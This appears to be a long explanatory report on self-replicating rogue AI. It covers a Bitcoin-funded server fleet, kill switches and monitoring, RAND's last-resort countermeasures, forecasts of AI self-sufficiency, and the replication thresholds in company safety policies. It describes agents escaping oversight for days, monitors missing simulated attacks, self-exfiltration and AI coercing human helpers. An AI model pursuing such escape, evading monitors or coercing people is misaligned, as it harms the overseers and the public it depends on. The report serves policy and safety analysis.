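The loop of earning, renting and copying doesn't need a language model. Dogariu and Pouwelse built one that runs on fixed rules, described in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026). In their design, each server shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its finances and extends its lease if less than 30 days remain. If it can afford to set up a second server and still keep a reserve, by default 90 days' worth, it does so and gives the new server part of its savings. A server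 within two days of losing its lease sends its remaining money to the richest of the others.

Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated a fleet of servers that buy more servers with Bitcoin. The simulation ran on one workstation, with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the shop that sells the servers. They used the program they would deploy in reality and changed only its timing, so that a simulated day passed in about 22 seconds.

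| | Run without income | Run with income |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 153 days | 510 days |
| Real time, approximately | 56 minutes | 3 hours |
| Servers started | 33 | 268 |
| Servers lost | 33 | 190 |
| Why it ended | The last server ran out of money | The workstation crashed |

Copies protect a system against the loss of any one machine, but they can also shorten its survival by using up its money faster, unless they bring in more. In the run without income, the first server received €10,000, enough to keep a single server running for more than eight years at €3.27 a day. The fleet instead grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and all of them were gone after five months.

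In the second run, the researchers' own program supplied the income, paying about ten times the servers' rent. Roughly half of the payments failed because the test network was overloaded, but the rest still easily covered the rent. The program stopped paying when there were 60 servers, because the workstation could not handle many more, and resumed when there were 40. The run shows that the renting and copying process works when money is abundant, but it did not test whether anyone would pay.

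Each new server inherited a slightly altered level of caution, which determined how large a reserve it kept before copying itself. Less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster while income continued and died no more often when it stopped, although Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected cautious servers to do better during these pauses. The pauses were probably too short for small reserves to matter. Rogue agents with easy access to money might likewise come to be mostly fast copiers, which would also be the easiest to notice. A long shortage could favour less noticeable ones.

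The costs support the argument about competition. Storage on these servers cost about €241 per terabyte per month, around ten times the price of commercial storage. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that the fleet's customers would be people whose material other hosts might remove. An AI agent would have even more trouble covering its costs, because a chip that can run a capable model rents for roughly ten times as much as one of these servers.

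A real fleet would also depend on many people. It would buy every server through one marketplace, SporeStack, and could not switch to another if SporeStack raised its prices or refused the orders. It would also need the companies that own the machines, people to operate the Bitcoin network, and customers to pay for the videos. Its most serious dependence is on a code repository, which each server checks for updates every minute. The servers run whatever they find there without verifying who wrote it, so whoever controlled the repository could shut down the entire fleet with one update. Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge this weakness and plan to replace the mechanism with voting.

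### What defenders could cut off

An agent is easiest to stop before it leaves the company that runs it. Even then, a strong AI system that runs across many computers can't be turned off by pulling a single plug, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from the office of US Rep. Lieu, cites the four days in July that OpenAI's agents spent unchecked online. OpenAI could have stopped them but did not recognise in time that it needed to.

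OpenAI's new procedure is meant to correct this. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who have to pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

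A company that deploys agents can also cap each agent's resources, total spending and number of copies in advance, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. These caps are useful against an agent that multiplies by accident, but they no longer apply to one that has found its own money and machines. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent uses. It has the same limitation, since an agent on a captured machine may not need any credentials that the deploying company controls.

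Once an agent has left its original servers, other people have to act to stop it. Cloud firms can close its accounts, demand proof of identity and look for customers who run large models and pay in unusual ways. These measures require telling the agent apart from legitimate customers. A firm might also lose income by closing an account it suspects an AI is using, so it has some reason not to investigate too closely. Cloud firms have no control over machines the agent has captured unless those machines are in a cloud data centre.

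Payment services have less power over cryptocurrency than over bank accounts. Qu and colleagues note that no one can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, because whoever has the keys controls the money. But to keep renting computers, an agent still needs a company that will accept the coins as payment or an exchange that will convert them into ordinary money, and governments can regulate both.

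Device makers can send updates that remove a program or close the flaw it used. Chip designers could go further by making advanced AI chips that run only with a valid licence, which the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024, according to Axios. If a chip stopped working when its licence lapsed, defenders would not need to find the rogue copy running on it. The think tank says that current versions of the technology would need hardening against attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every advanced chip. The scheme would not cover older chips already in use or small models on ordinary devices.

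Governments can order companies to do any of these things, and can cut power to a data centre if they know which one to target. Working out who is responsible may delay them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker correctly emerged as a key need, because the response to other countries depended on it. An attack by an agent that nobody controls could look like one by a foreign state, especially if the agent was running on servers in that state's territory.

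Air and colleagues warn that replicating agents would have "no single off switch". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls measures such as shutting down servers ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. The first statement is correct, but the second doesn't follow from it. Defenders have never had such a switch for ordinary worms, yet removal still works when it is faster than the spread. They can also cut off the few resources that many copies share, such as a server marketplace or a wallet. Getting rid of the weights would be much harder, because anyone who saved the file could start the system again years later.

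### RAND's study of last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examines what options would remain if measures like these failed. Vermeer assumes an AI system that has spread or is about to spread around the world, threatens human survival or the US government, and might keep working without human maintenance. The study covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

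The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The attack could harm people, who would lose electricity and communications, more than it harmed the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

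Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very damaging, because hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it. It might also not be possible. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

| Target | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| The largest networks, which pass traffic between all the others | Many are outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together |
| The 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
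| Exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links |

The second option, disabling the domain name system, looks the most practical in theory because only twelve organisations run the root servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the system exists mainly because people can't remember numerical addresses, so losing it would hurt them more than a capable AI. Disabling 10 to 20 major exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic, but other routes would remain. None of the three options would remove copies that were already running. People would have to find and delete those copies afterwards, and organise the work without the internet.

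Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other programs. One type would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete its copies. The second type could use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered machines. But a program might need so much independence to win that it would be hard to control, and restricting it might make it lose. Vermeer judges this approach more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative.

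Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and planning with other countries more important. His conclusion is convincing for the case he considers, but that case is extreme. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres and isolating parts of a network, which he says would probably be better if defenders could identify specific targets. A rogue agent that rents a few hundred servers would present such targets. The most useful preparation against such an agent might be an agreement between governments and hosting companies on who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, and how quickly the company must comply.

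## Self-sufficiency: whether AI systems could survive without people

A rogue agent that evaded every attempt at removal would still rely on the people who run power stations, networks and chip factories. An AI population that could also survive without those people would be self-sufficient. No such population exists, and forecasters disagree by decades about when one might. Most of the disagreement is about robots, factories and supply chains, which the replication tests of the past two years did not cover.

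### Cotra's test

Ajeya Cotra defined the milestone in January 2026, when people could no longer agree on what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) meant. Some commentators were already applying the term to Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra wanted something easier to picture, and asked whether AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. ("Indefinitely" here means until it reaches hard physical limits.)

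The sudden deaths end all human help at once. They also make the test easier in one respect, because the AI systems are left with full warehouses and undamaged power lines, which they might not have if they had just fought a war against humanity.

Whether AI systems pass the test depends on deployment as well as ability. Systems able to run power stations could still fail if people had kept those jobs, unless the systems improvised a solution. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition. She expects that once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers will race to let them, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay this by no more than a couple of years. Someone who doubts this disagrees with her about how industries adopt technology, which is more useful to argue about than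 the meaning of "AGI".

### What would have to keep working

To survive without people, AI systems would first need a reliable supply of electricity. Power plants and grids have many parts that break, and AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, points out that people are essential to many stages of producing replacements. Robots would have to take over all of this work, and also maintain the data centers and each other.

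The chips wear out too. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, lasts about five to seven years. If chips last six years, a population of AI systems running on a million of them would need about 167,000 replacements a year to stay the same size.

Making a new chip starts with high-purity quartz, which comes from specialised mines. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and lithography machines, which are made in other factories, etch circuits onto them. According to AI Impacts, each step has only a few key companies, and the steps take place in different parts of the world. The AI systems could put off the need for new chips for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually, after which growth would require more mines, factories and power stations.

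Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect the grid from damage by geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances caused by the sun. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know today. That makes her requirement that the systems survive indefinitely very demanding. A population that could last fifty years without people but couldn't adapt to a shortage of some metal would fail her test.

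Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to sustain themselves, from self-repair and spare parts to energy supply and communication. He concludes that complete self-sustainability could take more than a century at current levels of technology, and much less if people helped. This forecast is weak because Yamakawa got his difficulty ratings by asking language models, which had no special insight into the question in 2024. The list is more useful, though ChatGPT supplied part of it.

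### Adequacy: limping along with nobody there

In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also defines three thresholds on the way to full automation. Each is based on what happens to a sector's output when people stop working in it.

| Threshold | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps catastrophically, but not to zero |
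| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AI systems were gone instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

Every major sector is still below adequacy. If nobody could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and the harvest would be zero, as it would have been a thousand years ago. Taking away the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines need each other. Chess is an example of supremacy, since computers playing alone now win more games per dollar than computers with human partners, who only add to the cost.

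Cotra applies the three thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power and everything else needed to build and run AI systems, giving the six milestones of the title. She judged AI research to be very close to adequacy, though her best guess was that agents working alone would get hopelessly stuck within weeks. She also expects nobody to notice when research first becomes adequate, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it. This applies even more to production, because no chip maker will send its whole staff home to test whether the plant can keep running, even poorly, without them.

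Adequacy in AI production comes close to self-sufficiency, but the amount of output matters. An unattended industry that could make 10,000 chips a year, each lasting six years, would be adequate but could never keep more than 60,000 chips running. A population that started with millions of chips would shrink to that size, and it could grow again only if the industry could also expand.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports Cotra's median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032, and late 2034 for a similar milestone that also requires the ability to win wars. Parity comes after adequacy, so her estimates imply that barely self-sufficient AI would probably arrive before mid-2032. In her account, AI systems that had taken over AI research would produce successors able to learn new skills from far less data, including mining, electrical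 engineering and operating robots. The remaining work would mostly be building enough machines for them to operate.

### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks that last step will take the most time. He and Cotra debated the question in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, with Clara Collier as moderator. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in January she wrote that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

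Lee relies mainly on the record of earlier robots. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small delivery robots from Starship were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no technological breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo's self-driving taxis now work, but he expects it to take years for most taxis to become driverless. Once there is a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years before there were 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

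Cotra's forecast assumes that people will automate software and physical work at the same time, and that AI systems will become much more intelligent as they do. Lee's examples come from a period when human engineers solved every problem, so they may overstate how long the engineering would take with help from more intelligent AI systems. The examples are better evidence about delays that intelligence shortens less, such as factory construction and regulatory approval.

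### Hands

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. Dancing is fairly easy, but picking up an object without crushing it takes the right force, and the human hand has many touch sensors and very fine control. Collier cited an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals that guide human hands, so they don't have the data to train a robot to use those signals. She also gave the usual reply that robots can combine other sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for the weaknesses of cameras.

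Cotra thinks the AI controlling robots is more likely to be the problem than the robots' hardware. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) has the best evidence for this. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery the same way. Amputees farm and weld with a prosthesis made of two rigid hooks with no sense of touch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a human-controlled surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. In each case, a machine with a crude or unusual hand does skilled work because a person is controlling it.

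These examples show that better control would let existing machines do much more, but not that it would let them do everything, because people chose tasks that suited remote control and were on hand to maintain the equipment. Lee still accepts part of the point, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after somebody had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

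The newest results suggest that control is improving quickly. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a single Google DeepMind model could direct a humanoid's entire body, though its dexterity still lagged. The company announced a successor on November 10. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. According to a Chinese-language report, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%. Taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table went from 29% to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. Gains of this size from a new model fit Cotra's view that software, rather than hardware, was holding robots back. But the new model still failed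 at sweeping about half the time, so the robots it controls are not ready to maintain a power station.

The most widely quoted figure is a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to a second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid called Apollo 2, made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the robot worked. If the robot attempted one task a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to notice and correct each one. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach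 99.99%.

### Breakdowns

Repair gets less attention than dexterity, but it may be the stronger part of Lee's argument. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. He asks what happens if an elbow motor fails every week and the robot has to go back to the factory.

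Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it broke beyond repair after one week, it would have done about $5,000 worth of work. Lifespan also determines how many robots can be in service. Factories that make 5 million robots a year can sustain 25 million if each lasts five years, but fewer than 100,000 if each lasts a week and nobody can fix it. If robots could repair one another cheaply, frequent breakdowns would matter much less. The published results from the Mercedes-Benz trial don't cover robot lifespan or repair.

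*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, far short of 5 million a year, with production doubling every six months. Cotra asked Lee whether such a trend would be worth extrapolating once it had clearly started with good enough robots. Lee agreed that costs fall fairly predictably once mass production is under way, but did not agree that repairability would follow. Denain and Rivière are cautious about the current trend because most humanoids can't do much useful work yet. The buyers are largely researchers and marketing departments, whose demand is weak evidence of what factories will want.

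They also looked at what would limit production if humanoids suddenly became very useful. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear units that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, or more, which could reduce the number of robots built. At the fastest, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

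Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Those numbers are consistent with Cotra's ten-year forecast only if capable robots arrive soon. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary people run the expansion. Robots that helped to build robots could speed it up, although *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects people to help build and test the first sophisticated ones.

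### What the chip workers know

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. AI Impacts makes the same point about the wider supply chain, where engineers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

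Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge before the systems need it to survive, because automating the work is profitable. She added that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first answer is more convincing, because AI systems would then have the knowledge before anyone disappeared. Trial and error takes time and uses up materials, and existing chips would be wearing out in the meantime. If relearning took as long as Lee fears, most of the GPUs would reach the end of the five-to-seven-year lifespan given by AI Impacts before it was complete. AI systems do have an advantage over Lee's stranded humans, because once one copy had worked out the right settings for a machine, every other copy could have them immediately.

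An AI that relied on skills it had never used would be taking a large risk with its own future. AI Impacts argues that it would have to practise first, and that people would notice an AI running a trial chip plant much more easily than an AI lying about its aims. A reader objected that the post overstates such difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. The objection is partly fair, because people could provide the practice themselves by gradually giving AI systems the real work in real plants. Nobody would find that suspicious, since Cotra expects companies to do it anyway.

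### Who would pay for the last one per cent

Whether chip factories become fully automated depends on money. Collier suggested that a chip factory that runs itself would be hugely profitable for its owner. Lee wasn't sure, because saving the salaries of thousands of workers would be only a modest gain if the machines ran no faster without them. He assumed that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work and that the remaining workers handle exceptions, such as a machine that breaks during the night shift.

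Cotra replied that the profit is in building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply, and there are too few trained workers to staff new factories quickly. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he questioned whether robots would remove the shortage if the scarce resource is experts' unwritten knowledge, which brings the argument back to the previous crux.

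For most jobs, Lee expects the cheapest arrangement to be a specialised robot plus a person. A robot bolted to the floor does 90% of the task, and a person brings it the box of parts so that it doesn't have to walk. Companies would then automate 95 to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest, because automating the last part would cost more than it saves. This is a serious problem for a ten-year forecast that depends on ordinary commercial incentives, because no company has a commercial reason to prepare for the death of its entire workforce. Cotra's test fails if even one essential plant still needs people for one task, however cheap that task is.

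The problem gets worse further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that chips and power plants require thousands of components, and that many of their makers have less reason to automate than TSMC has. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve most of this problem. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models later took on coding, essay writing and conversation together. If robots follow the same path, a robot bought for one task will be able to do others, so nobody will need a business case for automating each one. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree about which robots to watch. Lee would take a rapid rise in useful humanoids as evidence that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but produced few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would also count other kinds of automation if they took over more of the tasks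 involved in AI production.

### Routes that skip humanoid robots

Some production work may not need hands. Binder notes that production demands dexterity today because engineers designed it around human workers. A tool can be built into a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it. Rebuilding the world's factories this way would take time, but new factories could use such designs from the start.

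Cotra also considers a more radical route. Very intelligent AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves within hours using common elements, so such machines are physically possible. They could replace mines, chip plants and humanoid robots together, in which case people tracking robot production would get no warning. Lee accepts that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop. He compares it with flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects but are nowhere near building one that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Neither has much evidence on this question, and Cotra claims only that nobody can safely put the probability very low.

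AI systems in space could escape human interference, but they would depend on Earth's economy for a long time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats self-sufficiency there as a gradual process, in which AI systems would get bulk materials locally but still import precision components, specialised tools and spare parts from Earth. A chip factory is likely to be among the last things they could build for themselves.

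### How many people would still be needed

Cotra calls full self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker milestones may be more useful for policy. The obvious measure is how many people an AI population needs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. Nobody has produced the detailed map of mines, factories and power plants needed to check her guess. She would like someone to make one and update it as the number of people needed falls.

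She asked Lee about a world with millions of robots in which a few thousand people did the small tasks that remained. The people would need no special training, because they would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI that had all the knowledge would tell them what to do. Lee agreed that AI systems could in theory run a society like this a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. But he said it would take far more than thousands of people. He first estimated tens of millions, and later said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

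Suppose an AI population needs the work of 5 million bodies. If robots did 99% of it, the top of the range Lee expects companies to reach, 50,000 people would have to do the rest. To reduce that to 5,000 people, robots would have to do 99.9%.

Lee's main reason for a higher number is that the work is spread across distant places. People have to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and step in when a machine jams at a mine in Chile. A worker with spare time in Chile can't use it to fix a cable in Norway. If 20,000 sites each needed one person present at all hours, they would require more than 80,000 people working forty-hour weeks, however little each of them did. The count also has to include anyone who provides the workers' food, housing and medical care. AI systems could reduce the number by using fewer, larger sites or by letting some repairs wait. A few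 thousand people seems possible only if somebody had deliberately designed the industry to need so few.

The earpieces would make up for a lack of knowledge better than a lack of skill. An AI could tell an untrained person which valve to close, but a person can't weld well just by following instructions. In a related remark about robots, AI Impacts says that particular crafts take a long time to learn even though nearly everyone has the hands for them. A small workforce would therefore need some skilled people, or time to train them.

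A task that only people can do would limit an AI population's survival far more than its growth. Binder calculates from US government data on 402 industries that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. He argues that leaving a few tasks to people would not change this much. If people had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument holds only while the workers are alive and willing to work. In Cotra's test, the same economy would stop once it ran out of whatever the human-only tasks had supplied.

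Cotra thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand also matters a great deal because an AI could more easily coerce a few hundred or a few thousand people, or find that many willing to defect, than control tens of millions. The AI would have a reason to keep these helpers alive, at least until robots could do their work.

### How small a start would be enough

An AI population could become self-sufficient by starting with an industrial base smaller than the whole of human industry and building it up. People were debating how small that base could be before Cotra proposed her test.

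In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin describes an AI that starts by gaining control of a whole country through human allies. It then has robots build more robots, including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. He leaves out superintelligence and microscopic machines because many people find them hard to believe in. He thinks the process might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The robotic economy would eventually have to be comparable to the whole world economy, partly so that it could survive retaliation. Turchin admits that this economy would be hard to hide and that the AI would be most vulnerable while building it. A year looks very short beside Denain and Rivière's figures, since a single robot factory can take that long to build.

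Participants in an online debate about AI takeover considered a far smaller case, in which everyone has died and one AI remains. It has the intellect of a brilliant scientist and runs on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI gains another copy of itself. The robots repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Houses and data centres contain an enormous number of usable chips, so the population of AIs could become large before they had to make any.

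A sceptic replied that without people, power generation would fail within weeks, and the robots and chips would fail soon after. He thought that rebuilding an industry able to produce robots could take at least 300 years. When the other side pointed out that the AI in the example ran on a solar panel, not the grid, he agreed that it could eventually rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

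The concession is limited because it assumes an AI that fits on one chip. Today's largest models need more than one, so salvaging a single GPU from someone's house would not add another copy. If human-level AI needed a working data centre, the population would also need far more power than a few salvaged panels provide, and the sceptic's original objection would mostly stand. The example also assumes that the robots have a very capable operator. Students have built robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal, but a person controlled them remotely.

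The two sides also made different assumptions about what a chip industry requires. The existing one is extremely complicated, but companies optimised it for cost, and an AI with no competitors could accept much worse methods. One suggestion was to draw circuits with beams of electrons. Electron-beam machines are far easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines, but they are so slow that an AI would need warehouses full of them. This is a good reason not to treat today's supply chain as the minimum, but it doesn't show how small the minimum is, since even the simpler machines need pure silicon, precise parts and steady power.

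The time the AI would have for building such an industry depends on how long salvaged chips last. The optimists in the debate thought well-kept GPUs could run for decades, while AI Impacts gives five to seven years. Suppose the AI starts with 100 million chips. After thirty years, about 1.6 million would still work if half of the remaining chips failed every five years, or about 35 million if half failed every twenty years.

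## How companies, evaluators and governments treat self-replication

Company policies and laws deal with stages much earlier than self-sufficiency, mostly with what a model can do before its developer releases it. In 2023, Anthropic had a rule requiring it to tighten its security if a model showed early signs that it could replicate. As of late 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has such a rule, although agents have become much better at replicating.

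### How a threshold works

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) requires the company to show that each notably more capable model falls short of the thresholds, or else to act as though the model had passed them.

A threshold can take effect before anyone is hurt, but only if the chosen ability tracks the danger and the tests detect it in time. Because models keep improving between tests, Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin. The company would test again whenever a model's effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and it aimed for the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model just below the warning level at one test would then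 still be below the danger level at the next.

### The trigger of 2023

Anthropic (2023) named its tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model could move to ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability".

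Anthropic developed the replication test with ARC Evals (now METR). Each task would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered ASL-3. Anthropic would then have to protect the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. If it wasn't ready to do so, it would have to pause training.

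This was a low bar, because the testers would supply funded accounts where a task needed them and nobody would try to stop the model. Anthropic wrote that a model at this level would probably not survive in the real world or get past even simple security around its own weights. Its main worry was that somebody would steal and misuse the model. It saw a smaller risk that later improvements would enable the model to spread.

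In the policy's sketch of higher levels, an ASL-4 model might replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, although people could still stop it with a focused effort. Anthropic thought a system able to survive long-term "against concerted human resistance" might belong above ASL-4.

Other companies soon included replication in their policies. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, covered replication under a broad category called Model Autonomy. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware.

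### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint" in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not by itself require stronger safeguards. The policy mentioned autonomous replication only as an example of what might lie beyond the checkpoint.

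A critic on the LessWrong page *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the change unsettling and complained that Anthropic had not explained it. But the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a brief reason. Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3.

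That is plausible, since Anthropic had said from the start that a model at this level would probably not survive in the real world. But that is a reason to raise the threshold for replication, and Anthropic did not do so. It never adopted the idea of a higher threshold for models that could survive indefinitely.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped replication from its table of thresholds, but replication had already stopped being a trigger 16 months earlier. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. The word "replication" appears only in its changelog.

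Version 3.0 made a larger change that affects all the thresholds. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. A threshold in the new table therefore binds the company less than the replication trigger did in 2023.

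Anthropic still assesses the danger, but it is no longer obliged to act when a model reaches a particular replication score. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists eight ways in which a model could commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, including self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation and a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. This kind of assessment can take account of security and monitoring, which a test score does not reflect.

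### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split Model Autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said its accounts of how replication could cause such harm were not yet mature enough. It said it might track replication later, but named no test result that would lead it to do so.

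The research category is narrower than its name suggests. It covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, but only if it does so without abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A worm that spreads by hacking would therefore largely fall under cybersecurity, which does have thresholds. The remaining cases are closer to the agents METR describes, which fund themselves through fraud and rent their servers.

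The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that replication belongs at the top level even if nobody can specify the harm that would follow. It calls defending only against moves that one can describe in detail a doomed approach. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, because OpenAI's agents found a way out that the company had not prepared for. However, if replication became a tracked category without an agreed measurement, staff would not know what to test or when to act.

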